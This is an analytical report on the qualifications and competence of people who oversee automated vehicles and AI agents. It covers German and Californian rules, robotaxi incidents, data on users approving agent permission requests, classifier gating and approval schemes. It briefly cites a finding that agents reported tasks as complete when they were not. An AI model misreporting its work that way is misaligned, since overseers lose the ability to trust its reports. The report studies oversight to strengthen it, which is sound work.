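A test driver sits in the driver's seat of a prototype, watches both the road and the system, and takes over immediately if something goes wrong. A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle from elsewhere over a data link. A remote assistant responds to queries from the vehicle or suggests what it should do next, but doesn't steer it. A technical supervisor, a role that comes from German law, authorises manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and can deactivate its automated driving.

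The test driver is on the loop, since the car keeps driving unless the driver acts. A remote assistant is in the loop for a single decision if the car waits for an answer, and may not see any of the rest of the journey. A remote driver is an operator in the ordinary sense.

Remote driving and remote assistance can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines a remote assistant as someone able to provide "information or advice" that helps a vehicle continue its trip. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department took these definitions from SAE International after companies complained that its earlier wording didn't match industry standards. The distinction matters to companies because a remote driver needs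 a personal permit and a remote assistant does not.

### The test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the test driver to intervene. The driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

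The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers ineffectively and for not adequately addressing automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with watching a system that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. A camera in the car filmed the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

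A competence test would probably not have prevented this death. The driver could operate the car, and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone, but nobody checked whether she was watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Green warned about this pattern in his criticism of human oversight policies.

SAE revised J3018, its guidance on test drivers, in December 2020. The document covers how developers should select and train these drivers and manage their workload. BSI published a similar guide, PAS 1884, in 2021. Both offer only recommendations.

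California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets binding rules for test drivers. A driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point, no fault in a crash that injured anyone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company's training must include instruction behind the wheel on what its system can and cannot do, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology, so that a newcomer doesn't supervise the least reliable prototype. The rules do not require a test of how often the driver notices a fault.

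California has stopped collecting some evidence about test drivers. Companies used to report every time a driver switched off the automated mode, including as a precaution. The California DMV concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and now asks only about takeovers after a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably. The new figures are more useful for judging the car but less useful for judging the driver, because they leave out unnecessary takeovers.

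### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021, Germany legalised the regular operation of driverless vehicles in areas that the authorities approve. The government argued in its bill to the Bundestag that national rules for the vehicles and the people involved were necessary because no harmonised international rules existed.

By law, the vehicle should first try to handle difficulties itself. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. Under the provisions quoted by Fischer (2025), a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere safe with its hazard lights on. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to the technical supervisor, who assesses them and can authorise one. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor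 has approved it.

The law requires the vehicle to signal the need for a decision with a sufficient time reserve, so that the supervisor has time to think, but it does not specify a number of seconds. It also does not require the supervisor to watch every vehicle continuously.

The qualifications are in an implementing ordinance, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which the German legislature last amended in May 2026. A technical supervisor needs:

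- a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- successful completion of the manufacturer's training on that vehicle
- a driving licence for the vehicle's class
- a record that shows reliability, which more than three penalty points rule out

The supervisor may delegate work to helpers with at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train these helpers at least once a year, including on significant changes to the vehicle or its driving function. Each course ends with a practical test in which they handle simulated malfunctions.

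This is one of the few legal requirements anywhere for people who supervise an AI system to practise on its failures and pass a test. Oddly, it applies to the helpers and not to the supervisor, who needs an engineering degree and the manufacturer's course but takes no annual test. The degree is evidence that someone understands brakes and sensors, but weaker evidence that they can judge from a video image whether a van is parked or about to pull out.

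The industry association Bitkom's *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) objected to the degree requirement before the ordinance took effect. It accepted that the person in charge should be qualified, but argued that staff who help monitor a large fleet didn't need a completed technical education, and that requiring one would make recruitment harder. The ordinance's current text largely reflects this, since it requires helpers to have experience instead.

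The ordinance also provides for outside checks on staff. The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, needs a permit for the area of operation, which the authority grants only if the staff meet the requirements. The keeper must report any change of personnel immediately. The authority can inspect at any time and must revoke the permit if the staff no longer qualify. In February 2026, Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* called for simpler procedures, for example by having authorities retrieve register extracts themselves, which would reduce paperwork without lowering the standard for the supervisor.

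Before restarting a vehicle that has put itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the condition and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the keeper's staff must first remove it from the road and can investigate later from the stored data. The ordinance sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but this duty limits the number in practice, because when several vehicles stop at once, each needs its own investigation.

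### Driving from a distance

Germany regulates remote driving separately under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires after five years. The remote driver legally counts as the driver, must be in Germany and may drive only one vehicle at a time.

Candidates must be at least 21, work for the keeper and have held the right class of licence for three years without a break. They must meet the medical standard for drivers who carry passengers, hear adequately and be able to read the relevant information on the screen. The keeper trains them in eleven subjects, including transmission faults, the handover of control, the effects of workload on awareness, and cybersickness (motion sickness that screens can cause).

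The ordinance requires drivers to attend this training but not to take a final examination. The keeper must regularly check how safely each person drives, by accompanying or recording journeys or by using a simulator, and must retrain them after technical or operational changes. Drivers who no longer perform safely must not work. Regular checks and retraining are a sensible way to deal with machines that change every few months, although the ordinance lets the keeper decide how often to check and what the pass mark is.

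DSLV, the German freight forwarders' association, had objected to the draft in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024), pointing out that hauliers, car rental firms and car-sharing companies don't run driving schools and would struggle to set up training centres. The ministry nevertheless kept the training duty with the keeper. A small firm could reasonably ask why it may not send its drivers to a specialist, especially since the other ordinance relies on the manufacturer.

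The most precise requirement concerns delay. The time for the picture to reach the driver's screen, plus the time for a command to reach the vehicle, should not exceed 0.2 seconds in total. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels 2.78 metres in that time. If the delay grows, the equipment has to calculate a lower speed that keeps this distance the same:

adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ actual delay

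With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would have to slow to 40 km/h. The calculation covers only the equipment. A driver who takes one second to react adds nearly 14 metres at 50 km/h, about five times the distance added by the permitted delay. The ordinance sets no limit on reaction time and only requires the control station to display an estimated stopping distance that includes it.

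Little is known yet about how this work affects drivers, so each vehicle's keeper has to commission independent research on these effects. The final report is due three years after the vehicle is registered.

### California's rules for remote staff

California adopted its new autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026. A briefing for the California State Assembly (2026) called them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others follow in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

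Remote drivers need a permit and the same clean record as test drivers. The company must describe how it will prevent fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy lorries must also obey limits on working hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing.

The only entry requirement for remote assistants is a valid driving licence. The company must then train and assess them on the driving system, their tools and when to pass a problem to someone else. It may assign a request only to an assistant it has certified for that type of request, and it must keep a current list of who holds which certificate. For example, an assistant certified only to interpret roadworks could not answer a question about a police officer's hand signals.

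Certification by type of request is probably the best idea in California's rules. They specify the function before requiring competence in it, which few AI standards do. However, the company designs the assessment, decides what counts as passing and examines its own staff. The California DMV sees the course outline and any significant changes to it, but the rules don't require the company to submit individual results to the agency.

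The rules let each company decide how many assistants must be available, but the company has to explain how it decides. Its safety case has to describe response times and give the average and maximum communication delay. The only definite deadline the regulations set for people is 30 seconds to answer a call from the police, fire or ambulance services.

### Britain and the United Nations

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides journeys into those with a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who may have to take over, and those without. For a journey without one, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This operator is normally a company, so the Act uses the word much as European product law uses "economic operator". Most requirements for the company's staff will have to come from later regulations. In 2025 the government aimed to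 put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

The Act requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but sets no equivalent standard for the person in the control room. BSI's guide to human factors in remote operation, Flex 1887, partly fills this gap with recommendations that companies can follow before the regulations arrive.

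A United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, and the forum responsible for vehicle regulations was due to vote on it in June. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in use. These UN regulations cover vehicle approval, so countries still have to decide who may supervise the vehicles.

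### The main requirements compared

The British, SAE and UN texts set few fixed requirements for individuals, so the table covers only the German and Californian rules.

| | Technical supervisor, Germany | Remote driver, Germany | Test driver, California | Remote driver, California | Remote assistant, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Engineering degree or technician's certificate, driving licence | Age 21, licence for three years | Clean licence for three years, permit | Clean licence for three years, permit | Valid driving licence |
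| Training | Manufacturer's course | Eleven subjects, taught by the keeper | System's limits, defensive driving | System, tools and each type of task | System, tools and each type of request |
| Examination | Successful completion of course; annual practical test for helpers only | Regular checks, no fixed test | None specified | Company's own assessment | Company's own assessment |
| Vehicles per person | No limit | One | One | No figure | Company explains its staffing |
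| Response time | "Sufficient" reserve, no figure | Equipment delay of 0.2 seconds, or lower speed | Immediate takeover | No figure | Company describes its response times |
| Location | Not specified | Germany | Driver's seat | Not specified | Not specified |
| Fitness for duty | Reliability check | Medical standard, rest periods | Drink- and drug-driving record; working hours and drug tests for lorries | As for test drivers, plus a fatigue plan | None specified |
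| Records | Investigations after stops, helpers' training | Training and proof of requirements | Completion of training | Tasks each person may perform | Requests each person may answer |

Both jurisdictions examine remote drivers more closely than remote advisers, except that Germany requires people who authorise manoeuvres to have a degree. Neither jurisdiction sets a minimum detection rate or limits false alarms.

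### Can advice cause a crash?

Companies that run driverless taxis usually defend lighter rules for remote assistants by pointing out that the car remains in control. It brakes and avoids obstacles on its own, and it can stop if the connection fails. On this view, an assistant is like a passenger who tells a taxi driver which lane is closed, while the driver still looks before changing lanes.

This describes many requests accurately, but some of the advice concerns the very thing the car's software has failed to interpret. In January 2024, a car belonging to Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, ran a red light in San Francisco after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider who was entering the junction braked, slipped and fell. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its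 warning signals on. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Germany's requirement that the vehicle refuse a dangerous manoeuvre is a useful safeguard here, but it works only if the vehicle can detect the danger. In this case, the vehicle requested help because it could not determine whether the signals were on.

The distinction between advising and driving is even harder to defend for lorries. California's rules let a remote assistant help choose an alternative route when the police close a road, but forbid relying only on ordinary mapping software, which may not show height and weight limits. An assistant could cause a serious crash by sending a lorry towards a low bridge. Yet the assistant needs only an ordinary licence and whatever training the company provides, while a remote driver of the same lorry would need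 commercial driving qualifications and regular drug tests.

It would make more sense to base the requirements on the worst likely result of a supervisor's wrong answer. A supervisor needs little training to confirm that a passenger has closed the door, but may need as much training to confirm that a junction is clear as to drive through it.

Remote assistance doesn't help when events happen too fast for it, as a crash involving Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, showed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misread the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over and dragged her about six metres. It did this within seconds and without needing anyone's approval, so a remote assistant, however skilled, had little chance to prevent it. California suspended Cruise's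 driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

### How many cars can one person help?

After that crash, Cruise disclosed that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars received assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that around 70 assistants were on duty at any one time. Its fleet then had about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 per assistant if all were in use.

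Waymo can argue that it has more cars per assistant because its cars are better, and this may well be true. A car that needs help half as often takes up half as much of an assistant's time. A fixed legal maximum would ignore that difference and might give companies less reason to make their cars more independent. The same ratio could also be safe on quiet suburban roads but far too high in a city centre during a festival.

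But an average is a poor guide to the worst hour. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of them managed. But the power cut prompted so many requests at once that a backlog developed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

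Regulators have good reason to ask for evidence of response times when many cars call for help at once, as well as the usual number of cars per remote assistant. California requires companies to describe how they calculate staffing, which would let the state ask what happens if a fifth of the fleet calls within ten minutes. It doesn't yet set a maximum wait. Under such a limit, a company with very capable cars could employ fewer assistants, while one with less capable cars would have to hire more or run a smaller fleet.

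The location of remote assistants is also disputed, because Waymo disclosed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. Critics worry about communication delays, security and unfamiliarity with American roads. A long delay is dangerous for a remote driver but matters much less for an assistant whose car is standing still. Assistants do need to know local traffic rules well, but living in the country is only a rough indicator of that knowledge. The assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin was working in Michigan, where drivers also have to stop for school buses. A test with pictures of buses in poor light would probably have been more useful than a rule about where assistants work.

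## Supervising AI agents

The remote assistant who misjudged the school bus had to answer one question about one scene, but people who supervise AI agents rarely get such a clear question. An agent plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, databases and payment systems, and one person may have several agents running at once.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to reconcile invoices. The agent compares each supplier's invoice with the purchase order, emails the supplier about any discrepancy and issues the payment. It handles 400 invoices a day in about 12 steps each, or about 4,800 steps. A clerk who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need about 40 hours to check one day's work.

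### Why checking each step fails

Time is only part of the problem. A reactor operator trains for a known set of tasks, but if the clerk tells the agent to "sort out the overdue accounts", the agent largely decides what that involves. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

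Parts of the agent's work may also require knowledge that its supervisor lacks, such as the tax rules of a dozen countries. The supervisor then can't judge the agent's reasoning, but can still check the result independently, for example against the bank statement or by calling the supplier.

Some faults are visible only across several steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. It has a good reason each time, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. The invoice agent could do something similar by holding back every invoice without an order number. This sounds sensible, but it would mainly affect small suppliers, because they are the ones who usually leave the number out.

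Better screens might help supervisors judge an agent's requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment with four screens, in which 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one lists earlier steps in order of time and the other links them to show their combined effect.

### How often people approve without looking

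Many agents ask permission before certain actions, which formally keeps a person in the loop. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment described in the same article, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

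An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. A person acting as a second check after the classifier would therefore have added very little, although someone who saw only a few requests a day might look at them more carefully.

Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default approver for new sessions on several of its plans, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The controller of each step, as ISO/IEC TS 8200 uses the term, is now often a program.

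Many users had already stopped checking each step. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by Blockchain News, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

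Independent research also finds that many developers who review code carefully are less careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerns did this more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't show why those who knew of security problems reviewed actions less closely.

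Approval requests are partly to blame for weak supervision of AI agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105. Some users had turned approval off to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Others saw a command but not what it would do to their files. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An employer should therefore not treat a long record of approvals as evidence of trust or competence.

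People seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some plans must have been rejected because users changed their minds, not because the plans contained errors, but the rejections still show that users were reading them.

### Does Article 14 assume too much?

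In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the overseer abilities listed in Article 14(4) of the AI Act presuppose a form of control that is hard to establish for agents. A person would have to be able to follow the agent's behaviour in real time, and halting or undoing its actions would have to be technically possible.

AI agents can work too fast and on too large a scale for a person to follow. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if somebody has foreseen those events. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist once the agent has done something irreversible.

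If a supplier changes its numbering, the invoice agent might start paying some invoices twice. The clerk can press a stop button even if nobody foresaw this fault, but has to notice it first. If that takes until eleven o'clock, 60 payments may have gone out, and the wholesaler has to ask the recipients to return the money. The agent may also have stopped between paying an invoice and marking it as paid, so restarting it could cause more duplicate payments.

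The wholesaler can prevent most of this by having the agent prepare payments during the day and the bank release them at five o'clock. The clerk then has several hours to find duplicates, and the stop button works for the whole day's payments. Delaying emails would be less practical, because the agent has to send them promptly to resolve discrepancies. The objection is therefore strong for agents that take irreversible actions throughout their work, and weaker where a company can hold those actions and release them together. The European oversight standard includes a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, apparently with this difficulty in mind.

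Gardhouse and colleagues also find the deployer's duties limited. In their reading, the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement the more complex oversight measures that a provider specifies. Baum and colleagues read Article 26 more broadly and think it could require deployers to set an agent's limits in advance. The wording supports either view, and the Commission's guidelines on Article 26 could settle the matter.

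The dispute may make no practical difference to the wholesaler. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that processes invoices as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. Most such agents can therefore move large sums without being subject to Article 14 or Article 26(2).

### An approver for each action

Nannini and colleagues propose deciding separately, for each action, how much oversight it needs and who has the authority to approve it. The possibilities range from an audit afterwards, through monitoring, to approval before the agent acts. They distinguish this from permission, which only determines whether the agent may do something at all. The wholesaler might begin with a list like this:

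| Action | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Match an invoice with its order | Nobody beforehand; clerk checks a sample later |
| Pay a known supplier up to €1,000 when the documents match | Nobody beforehand, up to a daily total of €100,000 |
| Pay a larger sum, or pay despite a discrepancy | Clerk |
| Pay into a new bank account | Clerk, after calling the supplier |
| Pay more than €50,000 | Finance director |

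If 380 of the day's 400 invoices are small and match their orders, the clerk and the director have 20 requests between them. Spending 15 minutes on each would take five hours in total. The daily limit on total payments matters as much as the limit on each payment, because without it an error repeated across 380 small payments could cost up to €380,000 in a day.

Nannini and colleagues think a fixed list would still be too coarse. They want the software to assess each action just before it happens, using signals such as the model's confidence and unusual behaviour. A payment of €900 would normally go through, but would need approval if the agent had low confidence in its identification of the payee. Work that doesn't depend on the held payment would continue, so one unanswered request wouldn't stop the other 399 invoices. The system would record whom it notified, what they decided and why.

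The limits also have to be enforced outside the language model, for example by a payment system that rejects any sum over €1,000. If the limit is only an instruction to the agent, the model may fail to follow it.

This is the most practical of the three approaches, and it uses scarce attention well. But Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing infrastructure does all of it. The risk-assessment software can also be wrong, and the clerk never sees a dangerous payment that the software rates as safe. Somebody has to choose the thresholds and check them against results. If that person sets them too low, the clerk will again approve hundreds of requests by habit.

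### Judgement before the run

Baum and colleagues would have people exercise more of their judgement before the agent starts. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the invoice agent, it could include:

- purposes, such as paying correct invoices on time, and which to pay first when cash is short
- authorisation boundaries, such as paying only approved suppliers
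- considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as the harm a late payment does to a small firm
- escalation triggers, such as a new bank account or an unfamiliar currency

After a run, the person reads the records, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. Suppose the clerk finds that small suppliers waited 41 days to be paid and large ones waited 20. Nobody had decided to treat small suppliers worse, and each delay had a reason. The clerk would probably never have noticed the pattern by approving payments one at a time, but could now add a rule that the agent should ask for a missing order number within a day.

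The approach also helps establish who must answer for a failure. If the agenda never mentioned small suppliers, the person who wrote it must explain why. If it did mention them and the agent failed to follow it, the provider must explain. If the records showed the delays for months and nobody read them, the fault is in the inspection. Baum and colleagues hold that the person in charge owes an explanation even after doing everything reasonable, but they distinguish owing an explanation from being to blame. If employers and courts accepted that distinction, it would protect supervisors from becoming scapegoats.

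An agenda can't prevent an irreversible harm that nobody foresaw, since inspection comes too late for the first victim. Baum and colleagues therefore present agendas as an addition to intervention during the run. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can end up being just for show, and argue that companies should postpone high-risk uses of agents if the technology can't yet support real inspection and revision.

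This account covers a single person who sets the agenda and reads the results. In a company, the finance director might write the agent's limits while a clerk reads its logs, and neither may know what the other has learned. A standard based on this approach would have to assign both tasks and require the two people to talk to each other.

### What standards bodies have begun

In February 2026, NIST launched a programme on standards for agents. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. None concerns the knowledge or skill of the people in charge of agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a related request for information covered human supervision and escalation, but as controls that an organisation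 puts around its agents.

ISO and IEC are amending their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and Nannini and colleagues expect the amendment to define AI agents. They criticise the draft guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, for assuming that a system presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. This assumption fits a benefits recommendation well, but not an agent that delegates parts of its task to other agents.

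ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, is working on the cybersecurity of AI and digital products. Its working group on product security agreed to leave browsers with agent functions out of its browser standard because the technology was too new to standardise. The decision is defensible, but it leaves a widely used kind of agent without a specific standard.

As far as the published scopes show, none of these projects specifies what a person must know before supervising an agent. The standards bodies are concentrating on what agents may access and how other systems identify them. A supervisor needs those controls to enforce limits, but somebody still has to decide what the limits should be.

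### Setting limits, delegating and reading logs

Fast reactions matter less for supervising an agent than for driving a car remotely. A clerk supervising an agent that makes payments will seldom be watching when a wrong payment goes out, and can do more by setting good limits beforehand and finding patterns afterwards.

To set limits for an agent, a supervisor needs to know which actions are hard to undo and how small errors add up. To delegate a task, the supervisor has to describe it precisely, decide which cases to handle personally and say what would count as a correct result. A study cited by Baum and colleagues found that agents had reported tasks as complete when they were not, so the supervisor also has to compare the agent's logs with independent records, such as a bank statement that shows whether a payment was made.

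All three skills depend heavily on knowing the work. In the analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic counted an accountant who had never used the programming language Python as an expert, because the accountant could specify the reconciliation rules for a script and catch the case it mishandled. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with intermediate knowledge or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success in 4 per cent of cases and experts in 15 per cent.

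The comparison is partly circular because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and it counted people who corrected the agent as more expert. Finishing a task is also different from catching a harmful action. Even so, the results give employers reason to choose supervisors who know invoices over those who only know AI, and to have them keep reconciling some accounts themselves.

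These skills can be tested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a software background write limits on an agent's everyday actions, such as spending and deleting. The experiment measures whether the agent still completes the required work, how much unwanted action the limits block, how many requests people still have to handle and how long they spend on them. The wholesaler could run a similar test on a copy of its agent, using last month's invoices with a few errors added. A clerk whose limits stopped every wrong payment but also held up 200 correct ones would need more practice.

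## What an operator standard for one domain would contain

A wholesaler can decide for itself how many correct payments its clerk may hold up. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays has less right to set its own threshold, because its patients are the ones harmed if the threshold is too low, and they can't compare hospitals on it. A standard for that domain could set the threshold and specify how to test for it.

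Suppose the system reads chest X-rays and drafts a result for each. A reader, usually a radiologist, checks 100 drafts a day and accepts or rejects each one before it enters the patient's record. About one draft in 2,000 contains a serious error, such as a missed tumour. The indented clauses below are examples, written for this reference, of what a standard could require. No standards body has adopted them, and their numbers would need testing in practice.

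### One method, different thresholds

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes two layers of AI standards. Horizontal standards would specify methods, processes and the form of the evidence, and sector profiles would add operating conditions and thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai argue that no single threshold makes sense everywhere, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They therefore recommend that the horizontal standard contain "hooks", places where a profile can insert its own targets.

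Most of their examples concern the AI system's performance, but the same division would also work for the people who supervise it. A committee can write one method for all sectors for planting errors and counting how many a person catches, with the pass mark set in each profile. The table shows how two profiles might fill in the same hooks.

| Hook in the horizontal standard | Chest X-ray profile | Driverless vehicle profile |
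|---|---|---|
| Task | Accept or reject each draft | Answer requests from vehicles |
| Error that counts | A wrong draft that would change treatment | A wrong answer that could cause a crash |
| Minimum hit rate | 90 per cent | Set separately for each type of request |
| Limit on workload | Drafts per hour | Share of time occupied, longest wait |
| Trigger for retesting | New types of error after an update | The same, or a move to a new city |

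Bisconti and Galisai warn that, with two layers, the authorities for each may assume that the other is responsible for a particular control. The competence of overseers has already fallen into a similar gap between standards for providers and the duties of deployers. A horizontal standard could reduce this danger by making every hook compulsory, so that a profile without a minimum hit rate would be incomplete.

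Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended "periodic certification and refresh" for people who operate AI in American national security agencies. They wanted refresher training at regular intervals, when a system moves to an unfamiliar setting, and when developers revise the model, because an update can introduce behaviour that operators don't know. They used the word "certification" but described only training, with no test, pass mark or certifier.

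### Tasks and authority

A test needs a defined task, so a standard would begin with an analysis of the reader's job. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is a good model. It includes an analysis of how people and the system divide the work, what would happen if the system shut down, and whether users could take over its tasks at short notice, even after relying on it for a long time. Horvitz and colleagues also propose assigning each function to a specific person and reviewing the assignments as the model and its users mature.

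A clause could read, "The deployer shall name each reader and record which drafts that person checks, what information they see, which errors they must catch and how much time they have for each draft."

The analysis also shows who needs the power to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls this "causal power" and treats it as a condition for effective oversight, along with "epistemic access", roughly the ability to understand what is going on.

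Permission to stop the system is not always enough. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that an organisation can depend on a system so heavily that switching it off becomes practically impossible. If the hospital has halved its radiology staff since buying the system, patients may wait days for a diagnosis after someone presses the stop button. A clause on authority therefore has to cover reserve capacity.

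> Illustrative clause: Any reader on duty shall be able, without another person's approval, to stop the system from issuing further drafts. The deployer shall keep enough staff to read urgent X-rays without the system for at least five working days.

### Entry and training

Entry requirements are indirect evidence of ability, so a standard should have few of them. It should require a licence to interpret X-rays, because no test of AI errors can cover everything a radiologist needs to know. It should also require recent practice without AI, because a reader who has only checked AI drafts may have little independent judgement. Requiring a computer science degree would exclude many good readers and do little to help the rest find tumours.

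> Illustrative clause: Before taking the performance test, a reader shall hold a licence to interpret chest X-rays independently and shall have interpreted at least 300 of them without AI in the past year.

Training should concentrate on how the particular system fails. Horvitz and colleagues recommend practice in realistic situations and some education in error rates, such as the difference between false negatives and false positives. European law is more specific about the people who X-ray baggage at airports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in 2023, requires screeners who train in a classroom or on a computer to spend at least six hours on image recognition every six months. Their material may combine the test images that screeners miss most often with pictures of recently discovered threats.

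A hospital could easily copy that idea. If its readers nearly always notice when the AI misses a fracture but often overlook it when the AI misses a tumour behind the heart, they need more practice with those tumours. The provider would have to supply the examples, because one hospital sees too few errors to collect its own.

> Illustrative clause: The provider shall supply at least 20 example cases for each type of serious error that it knows the system makes. The deployer shall ensure that each reader works through these cases and learns the correct answer after each one.

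The same cases should not appear in the test, or readers could pass by remembering them.

### How many errors must a reader catch?

The hospital wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a reader catches at least 90 per cent of the system's serious errors. The shortest test that can show this allows no misses. A reader whose true hit rate is exactly 90 per cent has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n errors in a row. That chance is 5.2 per cent for 28 errors and 4.7 per cent for 29, so the test needs 29 errors to bring it below 5 per cent. The reader must catch all 29, and anyone with a hit rate below 90 per cent has less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

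Waiting for natural errors would take too long. At 100 drafts a day and one serious error in 2,000, a reader encounters an error about every 20 working days, so 29 errors would take about 580 working days, or more than two and a half years. The provider would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The hospital also wouldn't know about most of the errors the reader had missed. It therefore has to plant or simulate errors.

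The 29-error test protects patients from weak readers, but it also fails many good ones. A reader who catches 95 per cent of errors would fail it about three times in four. A longer test can allow a few misses while giving the same protection.

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true hit rate of 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
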